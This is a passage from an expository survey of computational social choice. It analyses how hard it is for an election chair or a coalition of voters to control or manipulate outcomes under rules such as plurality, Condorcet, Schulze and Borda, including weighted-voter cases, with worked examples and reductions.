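| Splitting candidates to stop one | Resistant | Immune | Immune |
| Splitting voters to elect one | Vulnerable if ties eliminate, resistant if ties promote | Resistant | Resistant |
| Splitting voters to stop one | Vulnerable if ties eliminate, resistant if ties promote | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

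The results for splitting candidates are the same for both candidate schemes. Condorcet voting never has more than one winner, so the tie rules don't affect it. All these results are for a chair who wants p to win alone, or to stop a candidate from winning alone. *The Last Voting Rule Is Home* (Maushagen and Rothe, 2020) notes that ties-eliminate fits this unique-winner model better, while ties-promote fits the model in which sharing first place is enough. It also settles the last open cases for maximin, which is resistant to every partition attack except splitting candidates to stop someone from winning.

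### Splitting voters under plurality

Plurality is the only rule in the table for which the problem is easy under one tie rule and NP-complete under the other. Suppose ties eliminate and the chair wants p to win, but p doesn't already win the whole election alone. Then p has to win one committee alone and can't finish first in the other, even in a tie, because p would then have more votes overall than any rival. So the other committee must either nominate a rival whom p beats head to head or end in a tie between rivals.

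For each case, the algorithm by Hemaspaandra and colleagues needs only a simple count:

- To get a rival a nominated, the chair puts all of p's voters in the first committee and all of a's voters in the second. Any other candidate must get fewer votes than p in the first committee and fewer than a in the second. The chair can arrange this exactly when no other candidate's total exceeds the combined votes of p and a, minus 2.
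- To make rivals a and b tie, where a has no more votes than b, the chair puts all of a's voters and the same number of b's voters in the second committee. Now the others may draw level with a there, so the limit for every rival is the combined votes of p and a, minus 1.

Suppose p has 20 votes, a has 30, b has 35 and x has 25, and everyone who does not vote for p ranks p last. The chair can still get p elected:

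| | p | a | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First committee | 20 | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| Second committee | 0 | 30 | 30 | 6 |

The first committee nominates p, the second nominates nobody, and p wins the final unopposed. With m candidates there are fewer than m² rivals and pairs of rivals to check, so the search is fast.

Ties can also eliminate the candidate with the most votes. If c has 50 votes, d has 30 and e has 20, the chair can put 30 of c's voters in one committee with all of d's, and the other 20 in the second committee with all of e's. Both committees tie, so c is eliminated. With 51 of the 100 votes, c would win at least one committee alone and then beat anyone in the final.

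If ties promote, a small committee can send many candidates to the final. For example, ten people who vote for ten different candidates nominate all ten. With 20 candidates, there are over a million possible sets of finalists. The chair is in effect choosing which candidates enter a plurality election, which is the hard problem discussed in the previous section.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues turn this into a proof, using the hitting set problem again. A small case has six elements, b1 to b6, and two sets, {b1, b2, b3} and {b3, b4, b5, b6}, and the task is to find one element that belongs to both. In the corresponding election the chair wants w to win, and c is the obstacle:

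| Voters | Number |
|---|---|
| Rank c first and w second | 22 |
| Rank w first and c second | 13 |
| Rank the members of the first set on top, then c | 4 |
| Rank the members of the second set on top, then c | 4 |
| Two for each element: rank that element first, then w | 12 |

The chair cannot keep c out of the final. To do so, two different rivals would each have to beat c in one committee. They would need at least 24 votes between them, and no two rivals have more than 23. What the chair can choose is which elements go through with w, by forming a committee of one w-voter and one voter for each chosen element. The other committee nominates c. The final then goes as follows:

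| Elements in the final | c | w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 | c wins |
| b1 | 26 | 23 | c wins |
| b1 and b4 | 22 | 21 | c wins |
| b3 | 22 | 23 | w wins |

Each set without a member in the final gives c four extra votes, and each element in the final costs w two. In general, if the limit is k elements and the chair promotes j elements that miss h of the sets, w's lead over c is

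1 + 2(k − j) − 2(k + 1)h.

This is positive only if h is 0 and j is at most k, so w can win exactly when the hitting set problem has a solution.

The same election shows why splitting candidates is hard under plurality, whichever tie rule applies. A chair who wants to stop c from winning can put c, w and b3 in one first-round group, where w beats c 23 to 22. To find such a group, the chair has to solve the hitting set problem.

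### One split is enough

Under Condorcet voting, a chair who wants to elect p through a run-off partition can skip this search. Twenty candidates can be split into two groups in more than half a million ways, but the chair needs to check only one of them:

1. Put p alone in one group and everybody else in the other.
2. Look for a candidate r in the large group who beats all its other members.
3. If there is no such r, p is the only finalist and wins. If there is one, p wins exactly if p beats r.

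For example, the three voters from the first section have a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a, so an ordinary Condorcet election has no winner. A chair who wants a to win puts a in one group and b and c in the other. Candidate b wins the second group, and a then beats b in the final. The chair can elect b or c by the same method. The chair fails only if some rival beats every other rival and beats or ties the chair's preferred candidate p.

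Unique-WARP is the axiom that a sole winner remains the sole winner when rivals drop out. Fitzsimmons and colleagues proved that, under every rule that satisfies it, if tied candidates are eliminated, the chair can elect p by run-off partition exactly when p wins with p alone on one side and all other candidates on the other.

To prove it, suppose this split fails. One possible reason is that p doesn't win even when standing alone, as some unusual rules allow. Then p cannot be the sole winner of any larger group either, since unique-WARP would make p win when standing alone. So p never survives a first round.

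Otherwise p goes through, and the only way to fail is for the large group to send a candidate r whom p does not defeat in the final. Now take any other split:

- If r is in p's group, p has to win that group alone to go through. By unique-WARP, p would then also be the sole winner against r, which contradicts the failure of the first split.
- If r is in the opposite group, that group is part of the large group that r won alone. By unique-WARP, r wins the smaller group alone too and goes through. Even if p reaches the final, p meets r there and does not win.

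So no other split works. The ties-eliminate rule is needed because it lets at most one candidate through from each group, so p and r face each other alone.

If one group skips the first round, unique-WARP is not quite enough. Fitzsimmons and colleagues describe a rule under which everybody wins if there are at least two candidates and nobody wins if there is only one. This rule never has a sole winner, so it satisfies unique-WARP. With candidates a and p, sending a to the first round leaves p alone in the final, where nobody wins, but letting both skip the first round makes both win. The rule violates ordinary WARP, since p wins when running against a but not when running alone. For rules that satisfy both axioms, such as Condorcet and approval voting, the chair again needs to check only the single split. A chair who wants to elect p can therefore succeed with one candidate scheme exactly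 when they can succeed with the other.

### Different schemes, same problem

Two control types collapse if they have the same yes-instances, meaning that on every input the chair can succeed with both or with neither. Some pairs of destructive types collapse under every voting rule, but researchers had studied destructive control for about seven years before anyone noticed. In *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012) observed that when sharing first place counts as winning, partition and run-off partition of candidates are the same problem under either tie rule for a chair who wants to stop a candidate from winning. The 2020 version of their paper has seven collapsing pairs.

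Six of these pairs come from the four types that combine either candidate scheme with either winner model, a destructive chair and ties that eliminate. In all four, the chair can succeed exactly when some group of candidates contains p but does not have p as its sole winner. If such a group exists, the chair makes it a first-round group, and p loses or ties there and is eliminated. Conversely, if the chair can stop p under any of the four types, p must have failed to win alone in a first-round group or among the finalists, and that set of candidates is the required group.

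If ties promote and sharing first place counts as winning, the same argument works with a group in which p is not even a joint winner, which gives the seventh pair. The argument fails if p has to win alone, because a candidate who ties for first place in the first round still advances.

Researchers who studied these types separately were therefore doing the same work twice. In 2005, for example, Hemaspaandra and colleagues gave separate and nearly identical proofs that plurality is resistant to each of the two destructive candidate schemes. Even when two types collapse, a split that works in one scheme may not work in the other. A chair who stops p in the final under one scheme may have to stop p in the first round under the other. Finding a split can also be harder than knowing that one exists. The 2012 paper showed that if factoring large numbers is hard, then under some specially constructed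 voting rules a chair can quickly learn that some kinds of partition attack will succeed but cannot quickly find the split.

Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, checked whether any other pairs collapse. The 11 standard actions are six types of partition (counting each tie rule separately) and five types of adding or deleting (counting the addition of candidates with and without a limit separately). With two goals and two winner models, this makes 44 control types and 946 pairs. Of these pairs, 322 can be compared. The problems in the other pairs take different inputs. For example, the input to a deletion problem includes a limit on the number of deletions, while the input to a partition problem has no such limit.

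Carleton and colleagues proved that no other pair collapses under every rule. One election where the chair can succeed with one type but not the other is enough to separate them. Some of their examples are tiny, but they needed a computer search for others, which have up to 18 votes and seven candidates. They also found 14 more pairs that collapse under approval voting, one more under veto and none under plurality.

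The extra pair under veto consists of the two winner-model versions of the problem in which the chair splits the voters to stop p and tied candidates are eliminated. With at least three candidates, the chair can always stop p. The chair picks two rivals, d and e, and puts the ballots that veto e in one committee and the rest in the other. Nobody in the first committee vetoes d, and nobody in the second vetoes e, so p can at best tie in each and is eliminated. In the nine-voter election of the first section, four voters veto x and five veto w. Splitting them this way leaves p tied with w at four points in one committee and with x at five points in the other, which eliminates p.

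*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) extended this work to seven more rules, including Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze, which are all based on pairwise contests. It found 64 new collapses and 1,901 new separations. More than half of the new separations came from general theorems, whereas earlier work had separated types one example at a time.

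Ranked pairs accounts for 55 of the new collapses. In the form studied there, it never elects more than one candidate, so winning alone is the same as winning, and promoting ties is the same as eliminating them. Each of the ten ways of adding or deleting to elect or stop someone has one pair of identical types. The four types are identical in each of the three partition schemes for electing someone and in splitting voters to stop someone, so these four cases contribute 6 pairs each. When candidates are split to stop someone, all eight types are identical, which gives 28 pairs. The total is 10 + 24 + 28 = 62, including the seven pairs that collapse under every rule.

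The other nine new collapses are under the Schulze rule.

The 2026 paper also proved that no constructive type coincides with a destructive one under any voting rule. The proof uses an election with one candidate, p, and one voter, where the chair has nobody to add, may delete nobody, and cannot change the result by splitting the candidates or voters. If the rule elects p, the constructive chair succeeds and the destructive chair fails. Otherwise the reverse happens, so the two types always give opposite answers to this input. This one argument settles 172 of the 322 comparable pairs.

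### Committees and districts

Authors often present voter partition as a model of redistricting. *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011) describes it as "two-district gerrymandering", and Maushagen and Rothe call it a simple model of gerrymandering. In *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014) object that the standard definition is far from the settings it is meant to describe. It allows a chair to divide a state of 100 million people into one district of three voters and another of everyone else. It also allows the split in the theorem above, which guarantees p a place in the final.

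Lopsided splits are sometimes realistic, for instance in party primaries where one party has only three members. But districts usually have to be about the same size, there are usually more than two of them, and the law may forbid separating people who live at the same address. Three proposed variants reflect these constraints: the two parts must be equal in size (or differ by one), the chair must form a fixed number of parts other than two, or certain voters or candidates must stay together. All three keep the final vote by the whole electorate, so they suit nominating committees better than a legislature, where the winner of each district takes a seat.

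Requiring equal parts leaves the partition of voters under plurality in P if ties eliminate, but the old algorithm no longer works. Suppose p has 5 votes, a has 6 and b has 3, and the b-voters prefer a to p. The old algorithm puts all of p's voters in one committee. With seven voters in each committee, that leaves room for only two others, so at least four a-voters go to the other committee, which nominates a, and a beats p in the final. The chair can succeed by moving one p-voter across:

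| | p | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Second committee | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Now the second committee ties and p wins.

Requiring equal parts can also make a problem harder. Weak Condorcet voting elects every candidate who at least ties each rival head to head. If ties promote, a chair who wants p to be the only winner of a run-off partition again needs to check only the split with p alone. With groups of equal size, the problem becomes NP-complete. Candidates who beat p have to go in the opposite group, together with others who can beat them there, and the size of that group is limited. The chair therefore has to find a small set of candidates such that everyone who beats p loses to at least one of them. This is the vertex cover problem, in which the task is to find a small set of points in a network that touches every line. Erdélyi and colleagues also constructed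 an artificial rule for which requiring equal parts makes an NP-complete voter partition problem easy.

Using more committees does not protect plurality when tied candidates are eliminated. For any fixed number of committees, the chair can try every combination of committee results, where each result is either a winner and their score or two tied leaders and their score. The number of combinations is large but polynomial.

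Requiring the chair to keep groups of voters together makes much more difference. Under plurality, control by adding voters, deleting voters or partitioning voters with ties eliminated is in P when the chair can treat each voter separately. Erdélyi and colleagues proved that all three problems become NP-complete when voters come in groups that the chair cannot break up. For example, a household may contain supporters of candidates p, a and b, and a chair who wants the supporter of p must take the other two as well.

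## Which attack is harder under the same voting rule

Whether manipulation or control is harder depends on the voting rule. Under some rules, a coalition can quickly work out which ballots to cast, while a chair who adds or deletes voters faces an NP-complete problem. Under other rules, the chair has the easier task. The harder attack can also change under the same rule when some voters carry more weight than others.

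### Six rules side by side

The first comparison gives all voters equal weight and allows any number of candidates. The attacker wants to elect a named candidate p.

| Rule | Manipulation by a coalition | Adding voters | Deleting voters | Adding candidates | Deleting candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant |
| Condorcet | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant | Immune | Vulnerable |
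| Approval | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant | Immune | Vulnerable |
| 4-approval | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant |
| Borda | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant |
| Schulze | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant |

The manipulation column and the 4-approval results count a tie for first place as a win. The control entries for plurality, Condorcet, Borda and Schulze come from the survey by Chen and colleagues, who define winning both with and without ties but do not say which definition their table uses. The choice makes no difference under Condorcet voting, which never elects more than one candidate. Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024) state in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* that the Schulze entries hold under both definitions. Menton and Singh (2012, revised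 2013) list the approval entries in *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* and count ties as wins.

Manipulation is easy under plurality, Condorcet and approval voting. Every member of the coalition ranks p first or, under approval voting, approves only p. No other ballot could help p more, so the coalition only has to check whether p wins. By contrast, a chair who adds voters under Condorcet or approval voting has to choose among ballots that help p against some rivals but have no effect, or hurt p, against others.

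Manipulation can also be the harder attack when all votes have equal weight. Under maximin, which scores each candidate by their worst pairwise contest, deciding whether two manipulators can make p win is NP-hard, but a chair can find in polynomial time which candidates to delete so that p wins.

The contrast under 4-approval depends on who composes the ballots. Suppose n manipulators all approve p, leaving each with three more approvals to give. A rival can receive at most n of these, one from each manipulator, and no more than would bring it level with p's final total. If no rival is already above that total, the coalition succeeds exactly when the rivals' maximums add up to at least 3n. To write the ballots, the coalition lists each rival's name once for every approval it will receive, keeping repeated names together, and assigns the names to its members in turn. No member gets the same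 name twice, because no name appears more than n times.

In the staffing election from Lin's hardness proof, p has no points, and Ann, Bo, the lathe, the press, the morning and the evening have one each. Two manipulators can bring everybody to two points if one approves p, Ann, Bo and the lathe and the other approves p, the press, the morning and the evening. A chair who may add two voters can do the same only if the pool contains two voters who approve p and split the other six candidates between them. If the only triples approved alongside p in the pool are Ann–lathe–morning, Ann–press–evening and Bo–press–morning, the chair fails because every two of them share a candidate.

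### Schulze voting

Schulze voting elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. According to Menton and Singh, its users include the Wikimedia Foundation, several branches of the Pirate Party, and MTV, which has used it to rank music videos.

If no candidate beats every rival, the rule also counts indirect victories. When a beats b and b beats c, a has a route to c that is only as strong as its narrowest victory. Candidate x defeats y if x's strongest route to y is stronger than y's strongest route to x. Every undefeated candidate wins.

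In an example by Menton and Singh, three voters rank a > b > c, three rank b > c > a, and two rank c > a > b. So a beats b by 2 votes, b beats c by 4, and c beats a by 2. The strongest route from b to c has strength 4, while the route back, through a, has strength 2. The routes between the other pairs are equally strong in both directions, so a and b both win.

Now suppose two more voters arrive who want c to win. They will both rank c first, but the order of the other two candidates also matters:

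| | Eight sincere voters | With two ballots c > a > b | With two ballots c > b > a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b by | 2 | 4 | 0 (tie) |
| b beats c by | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| c beats a by | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Winner | a and b | c | b |

Candidate c still loses to b head to head but can defeat b by the route through a, so the manipulators have to strengthen both c against a and a against b.

Müller and Kosub (2020), in *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such ballots for any number of candidates. For each rival x it computes a limit U(x), such that x's strongest route back to c has to stay below U(x) in every successful manipulation. A coalition with W votes can add at most W to any margin, so U(x) is at most the strength of c's best route to x with W added to every contest on it. Lowering the limit for one rival can lower it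 for others, and the algorithm repeats the calculation until nothing changes. The coalition can make c win alone exactly when, for every rival x,

(x's lead over c among the sincere voters) − W < U(x).

In the example, with one manipulator, U(b) is 3 and b's lead falls from 4 to 3, so the manipulator can achieve only a tie. With two, U(b) is 4 and the lead falls to 2, so they can make c win alone.

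The algorithm then constructs one ballot that every member of the coalition casts. Menton and Singh describe a case in which two manipulators supposedly have to vote differently to make their candidate the only winner, but Müller and Kosub's proof rules out such cases. Because all members vote alike, only their total weight matters, so the same algorithm also works when voters have unequal weights.

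Under Schulze voting, a chair who adds or deletes voters must work with their existing rankings, each of which strengthens some pairwise contests and weakens others, rather than write a ballot that strengthens the right path of contests. Both kinds of control are NP-complete, even when the chair only wants to stop a candidate from winning, which is computationally easy under plurality, Condorcet and Borda.

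Candidates also matter because other candidates' routes run through them. Chen and colleagues describe an election with 18 voters in which d beats b, b beats a and b beats c by four votes each, while a beats d, d beats c and c beats a by two votes each. Candidate d reaches a through b with strength 4, and every route back to d ends with a's two-vote win over d, so d wins alone. If the chair deletes b, only the cycle of two-vote victories remains, and a, c and d all win.

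Under Schulze voting, it is NP-complete to decide whether a chair can make a preferred candidate win by deleting candidates. Menton and Singh's original proof translated logical formulas into elections, but Maushagen and colleagues found a satisfiable formula with two clauses for which the chair cannot succeed in the corresponding election. They repaired the proof by changing the votes. Deleting candidates to prevent a particular candidate from winning is in P, while the survey by Chen and colleagues lists the complexity of adding candidates for the same purpose as an open problem.

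Ranked pairs also uses the margins of pairwise contests, but it does not share Schulze's weakness. In the table by Maushagen and colleagues, manipulation and all the ways of adding or deleting voters or candidates are NP-complete under ranked pairs, whether the aim is to make a candidate win or to keep one from winning.

### Elections with weighted voters

Weighted voting also occurs outside shareholder meetings. Faliszewski and colleagues mention a Swedish system from 1866 that gave the wealthiest members of rural communities up to 5,000 votes each. In a tenth of the districts, three voters together could decide the result.

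When voters have different weights, an attack can be hard with only three candidates. The exhaustive search that works for a fixed number of candidates relies on voters being interchangeable, but a voter of weight 8 can't be swapped for one of weight 3. Candidate control is still easy with few candidates, because ten candidates allow only about a thousand line-ups and the chair can recount the election for each.

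The input lists each weight as an ordinary number, so one voter of weight one billion takes ten digits, while a billion voters of weight 1 take a billion lines. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Dichotomy for Voting Systems*, point out that early hardness proofs did not account for this difference. Conitzer and Sandholm's proofs in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* used large groups of weight-1 voters, which take too long to write out for a valid reduction. Replacing each group with one heavy voter fixes the proofs.

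A scoring rule for m candidates gives α₁ points for first place, α₂ for second, and so on down to αₘ for last. For a fixed number of candidates, two theorems classify all such rules:

- Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra proved that manipulation by a weighted coalition is NP-complete if α₂ > αₘ, and in P otherwise.
- Faliszewski and colleagues proved that adding voters and deleting voters are NP-complete if the rule uses at least three different point values, and in P otherwise.

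The only rules that are easy to manipulate are therefore plurality, equivalent rules such as 3 points for first place and 1 for every other, and rules under which all candidates always tie. A scoring rule that is hard to control is also hard to manipulate, because any rule with at least three different values has α₂ > αₘ. The converse is false, since t-approval with t of at least 2 is hard to manipulate because it gives a point for second place, but it is not hard to control because it has only two values.

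With three candidates, and counting a tie for first place as a win, every combination occurs:

| Rule | Points | Manipulation | Adding or deleting voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | P | P |
| Veto, here the same as 2-approval | 1, 1, 0 | NP-complete | P |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Condorcet | – | P | NP-complete |
| Llull | – | P | NP-complete |

Llull's rule is a version of Copeland's rule that gives a candidate one point for every pairwise contest they win or tie.

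With six candidates and weighted voters, 4-approval is hard to manipulate and easy to control, the opposite of the result in the first table. Control becomes easy because, with so few candidates, there are only ten possible sets of three rivals that a ballot can approve along with p. Manipulation becomes hard because a coalition member of weight 8 gives 8 points to every candidate they approve, so the coalition can no longer distribute approvals one at a time.

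### Two reductions from the same puzzle

Both hardness proofs start from the Partition problem, which asks whether some of a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly half the total. The answer is yes for 3, 5, 6 and 8, which add up to 22, because 3 + 8 = 11. It is no for 3, 5, 6 and 10, which add up to 24, because no selection of them adds up to 12. Partition is NP-complete when the numbers may be large.

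The first reduction concerns manipulation under veto with candidates p, a and b, and simplifies the proof by Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra. The numbers, which sum to 2K, are the weights of the manipulators, each of whom vetoes a or b rather than p. One sincere voter of weight K vetoes p. The candidate with the lowest weight of vetoes wins, so p shares first place only if a and b each receive vetoes of weight at least K. The manipulators must therefore split their total weight equally between vetoing a and vetoing b.

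The second reduction, by Faliszewski and colleagues, concerns a chair who adds voters under Borda. One registered voter of weight K ranks b > p > a. The numbers are now the weights of the voters in the pool, who all rank a > p > b, and the chair may add as many of them as it likes. If the added voters have a total weight of L, the scores are:

- p: K + L
- b: 2K
- a: 2L

Candidate p at least ties b only if L is at least K, and at least ties a only if L is at most K. The chair must therefore add a weight of exactly K.

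| | Manipulators under veto | Chair under Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ballot | Weight 11, vetoes p | Weight 11, ranks b > p > a |
| Weights 3, 5, 6 and 8 | Manipulators, who all vote | Unregistered voters, who all rank a > p > b |
| The attacker chooses | Which rival each of them vetoes | Which of them vote |
| A successful choice | 3 and 8 veto a; 5 and 6 veto b | 3 and 8 vote; 5 and 6 do not |
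| Result | Each candidate has 11 points' worth of vetoes | Each candidate has 22 points |

The manipulators choose how each ballot is filled in, and all the ballots are counted, whereas the chair can only choose which ballots to count. Both attacks fail with the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 10.

These versions count a tie as a win. Doubling the manipulators' weights and giving the sincere voter a weight of 2K − 1 makes it irrelevant whether a tie counts as a win. An equal split then gives a and b 2K vetoes each, so p wins alone. Any other split leaves one rival with at most 2K − 2 vetoes, and that rival beats p.

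Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra extend the manipulation proof to other rules by adding filler candidates. Under 2-approval with five candidates, for example, each manipulator approves p and must also approve one other candidate. Two fillers start so close to p's final score that an approval from any manipulator would put either one ahead of p. Each manipulator must therefore give the second approval to a or b, and the manipulators again have to divide their weights equally between two rivals.

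The Borda proof also works for deleting voters. All the voters are now registered, and the chair may delete as many voters as there are numbers, which is all but one of them. If the chair deletes the voter who ranks b first, at least one a > p > b ballot remains and a wins. So the chair has to keep that voter and leave a total weight of exactly K among the others.

### When the heaviest voters are always best

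A chair who controls a three-candidate veto election with the same weights has a much easier task. Only voters in the pool who veto a or b can help p, and among those who veto the same candidate, a heavier voter is always at least as useful as a lighter one. If the chair may add ten voters, it can try the heaviest ten who veto a, then the heaviest nine who veto a together with the heaviest one who vetoes b, and so on, along with the combinations that use fewer than ten.

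The algorithm by Faliszewski and colleagues applies this idea to t-approval with any fixed number of candidates:

1. Discard the voters in the pool who do not approve p.
2. Group the others by the set of candidates they approve.
3. For each way of choosing how many voters to add from each group, within the limit, add the heaviest ones and check whether p wins.

Replacing an added voter with a heavier one who casts the same ballot leaves p's position unchanged against the rivals on that ballot and improves it against everyone else. The chair can therefore group voters by ballot and add the heaviest from each group first. Under 2-approval with five candidates, there are four groups, one for each rival approved alongside p. If the chair can add up to ten voters, there are at most 1,001 combinations to check, however many voters the pool contains. For deletion, the chair groups the voters who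 do not approve p in the same way and removes the heaviest from each group first.

Faliszewski and colleagues show with a small example why this fails under Borda. One registered voter of weight 1 ranks b > p > a. The pool contains two voters who rank a > p > b, one of weight 1 and one of weight 2. Adding the lighter voter brings every candidate to 2 points, so p ties for first. Adding the heavier one brings a to 4 points, p to 3 and b to 2, so a wins.

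A ballot with p in the middle helps p against one rival and hurts p against another, so too much weight can be as bad as too little. Under a rule with only two point values, a ballot gives p either the higher value, which cannot hurt p against anyone, or the lower one, which cannot help. A third value allows ballots that help against one rival and hurt against another, and the Partition problem can then arise.

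With an unlimited number of candidates, the groups become too numerous for this method. Weights then lower each of Lin's thresholds by one:

| Attack | Polynomial time with equal weights | Polynomial time with unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding voters under t-approval | t ≤ 3 | t ≤ 2 |
| Deleting voters under t-approval | t ≤ 2 | t = 1 |
| Adding voters under t-veto | t ≤ 2 | t = 1 |
| Deleting voters under t-veto | t ≤ 3 | t ≤ 2 |

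When voters have equal weight, matching methods can handle ballots that name two rivals, but unequal weights make those cases NP-complete. For deleting voters under 2-approval, any two different weights are enough to make the problem NP-complete. The proof by Faliszewski and colleagues reduces from exact cover and uses weights 1 and 2.

Suppose again that we must pick two of four triples so that they cover six names. Each triple gets two helper candidates, who start with 4 and 3 points, while p has 2 and each name has 3. One voter of weight 2 approves both helpers. Three voters of weight 1 each approve a different name from the triple and one helper, with two of them approving the first helper and one approving the second. The chair can bring both helpers down to p's score or lower by deleting either the heavy voter or all three light ones. Only deleting the light voters also takes a point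 from each of the three names.

The chair may delete eight voters. Every name has to lose a point, which takes at least six deletions and leaves at most two for the remaining helpers. So the chair has to delete the light voters of two triples and the heavy voters of the other two. This works only if the two triples whose light voters are deleted cover all six names.

Stopping a candidate from winning by adding or deleting voters is easy under every scoring rule, even with weighted ballots, because the chair can consider one rival at a time. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that a weighted coalition can also work out in polynomial time how to stop a candidate by misreporting its preferences under three-candidate veto and Borda.

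### Why Condorcet voting is the reverse

Under Condorcet voting, weights do not affect the manipulators' strategy, because all of them still rank p first. The chair's problem, by contrast, is NP-complete with three candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues prove this with another reduction from Partition. For the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8, it produces the following election:

| Voters | Weight | Ranking |
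|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1 | p > a > b |
| Registered | 22 | b > p > a |
| In the pool | 6, 10, 12 and 16 | a > p > b |

If the chair adds voters with a total weight of 22, such as those of weight 6 and 16, p beats both rivals by 23 to 22. If the added weight is less than 22, b beats both p and a, and if it is more, a beats both p and b.

In the elections used in the proof, some candidate beats all the others whatever the chair does. The proof therefore covers every rule that elects such a candidate, known as the Condorcet winner, including Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze. Under Schulze voting, manipulation is thus easy but voter control is hard, whether or not the voters have weights.

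Llull's rule shows the same contrast even though it always elects somebody, so the contrast doesn't depend on Condorcet voting sometimes electing nobody. With three candidates, once every manipulator has ranked p first, the rest of their ballots can affect only the contest between a and b. A tie in that contest gives both rivals a point, which is never better for p than giving a point to just one of them. The manipulators therefore never need to split their weights to create a tie. They can all vote p > a > b, or all vote p > b > a, and if neither works, no combination does.

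### Knowing that an attack exists and finding it

Finding a way to split the voters or candidates can be harder than telling whether one exists, and the same is true of finding a false ballot. Hemaspaandra and colleagues compared the two tasks for every standard attack, counting a tie for first place as a win. They assumed that P differs from NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have evidence that can be checked quickly. This is true if factoring large numbers is hard.

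| Attack | To elect somebody | To stop somebody |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Finding can be harder | Finding can be harder |
| Bribery | Finding can be harder | Finding can be harder |
| Adding or deleting voters or candidates | Never harder | Never harder |
| Splitting voters | Finding can be harder | Finding can be harder |
| Splitting candidates, with or without a run-off | Finding can be harder | Never harder |

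"Never harder" means that, under any voting rule, a fast method for deciding whether a successful attack exists gives a fast method for finding one. The results for splitting are the same whether candidates who tie for first in a first-round election are eliminated or advance.

A chair who can check whether adding some voters from a pool would work can also find which voters to add. If the answer for the full pool is yes, the chair removes one voter and asks again. If the answer is still yes, that voter stays out, and otherwise the voter goes back in. After one pass through the pool, every remaining voter is necessary, so adding all of them must work. A pool of fifty voters takes 51 questions.

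A similar search finds a way to split the candidates so that p loses. The equivalence between the two candidate schemes implies that the chair needs a group that includes p but in which p does not win. To find one, the chair removes other candidates one at a time, as long as some split of the remaining candidates would still make p lose. When no one else can be removed, p does not win among the remaining candidates, and they become the first-round group.

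A single manipulator cannot narrow down the possibilities in this way. An answer to the manipulation question shows only whether some complete ballot works, not whether a successful ballot could have, say, b in second place. Testing complete ballots one by one could take m! attempts.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that this obstacle can matter by constructing a special voting rule. The rule relies on a theorem by Borodin and Demers, who showed that under the same assumption there is a collection of logical formulas, all with solutions, that a computer can quickly recognise even though no fast algorithm finds a solution for every one.

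The rule reads a formula from the candidates' names and a proposed solution from the lower part of each ballot, by labelling the candidates 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on in alphabetical order. If the formula is not in the collection, nobody wins. Otherwise, the winners are the first choices of all voters whose ballots solve it.

When the formula belongs to the collection, a manipulator knows immediately that p can win, because the formula has a solution and the manipulator can rank p first and write that solution in the lower positions of the ballot. But finding that ballot requires solving the formula, and a fast method for doing so in every election would contradict the theorem.

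Nobody would use a rule in which the spelling of the candidates' names affects the result. Under the familiar rules, the greedy search constructs the manipulator's ballot, and the heaviest-first algorithm selects the voters to add.

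## When the chair and manipulators act in the same election

An organiser may have allies or opponents among the voters. In the hiring example of Fitzsimmons and colleagues, a department chair splits the faculty into panels. The chair also belongs to the systems group and can dictate how its members vote, so the chair can choose the panels and the group's ballots together. If the group instead opposes the chair, it might vote in whatever way keeps the chair's favourite from getting the job.

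In a model that combines control and manipulation, some voters are manipulators, whose ballots start out blank, and everyone else votes sincerely. If the chair adds voters, manipulators may be among the registered voters, the unregistered voters the chair can add, or both. The chair wants candidate p to win, and a tie for first place is enough.

| Situation | Question |
|---|---|
| The coalition helps the chair | Is there a control action, and are there coalition ballots, that make p win? |
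| The coalition opposes the chair, who moves first | Is there a control action such that, for all coalition ballots, p wins? |
| The coalition opposes the chair and moves first | For all coalition ballots, is there a control action that makes p win? |

A chair who can succeed by moving first can also succeed by moving second, because the same action works whatever ballots the manipulators cast. But a chair who can succeed by moving second may fail by moving first. For example, suppose three sincere Borda voters rank p > a > b, a > b > p and b > p > a, so each candidate has 3 points. One manipulator wants to stop p. The chair can add one of two voters, one ranking p > a > b and the other p > b > a.

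| Who moves first | First move | Reply | p | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | Votes a > b > p | Chair adds p > b > a | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chair | Adds p > b > a | Manipulator votes b > a > p | 5 | 4 | 6 |

If the manipulator moves first, the chair can see which rival the manipulator has backed and add the voter who ranks that rival last. If the chair moves first, adding either voter fails because the manipulator can back whichever rival that voter ranks second. Adding nobody leaves p on 3 points.

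### Counting the switches

The polynomial hierarchy ranks problems by how many times their definitions switch between "there is" and "for all" before reaching a condition that can be checked quickly. NP, which uses only "there is", and coNP, which uses only "for all", form the first level, and each switch adds a level.

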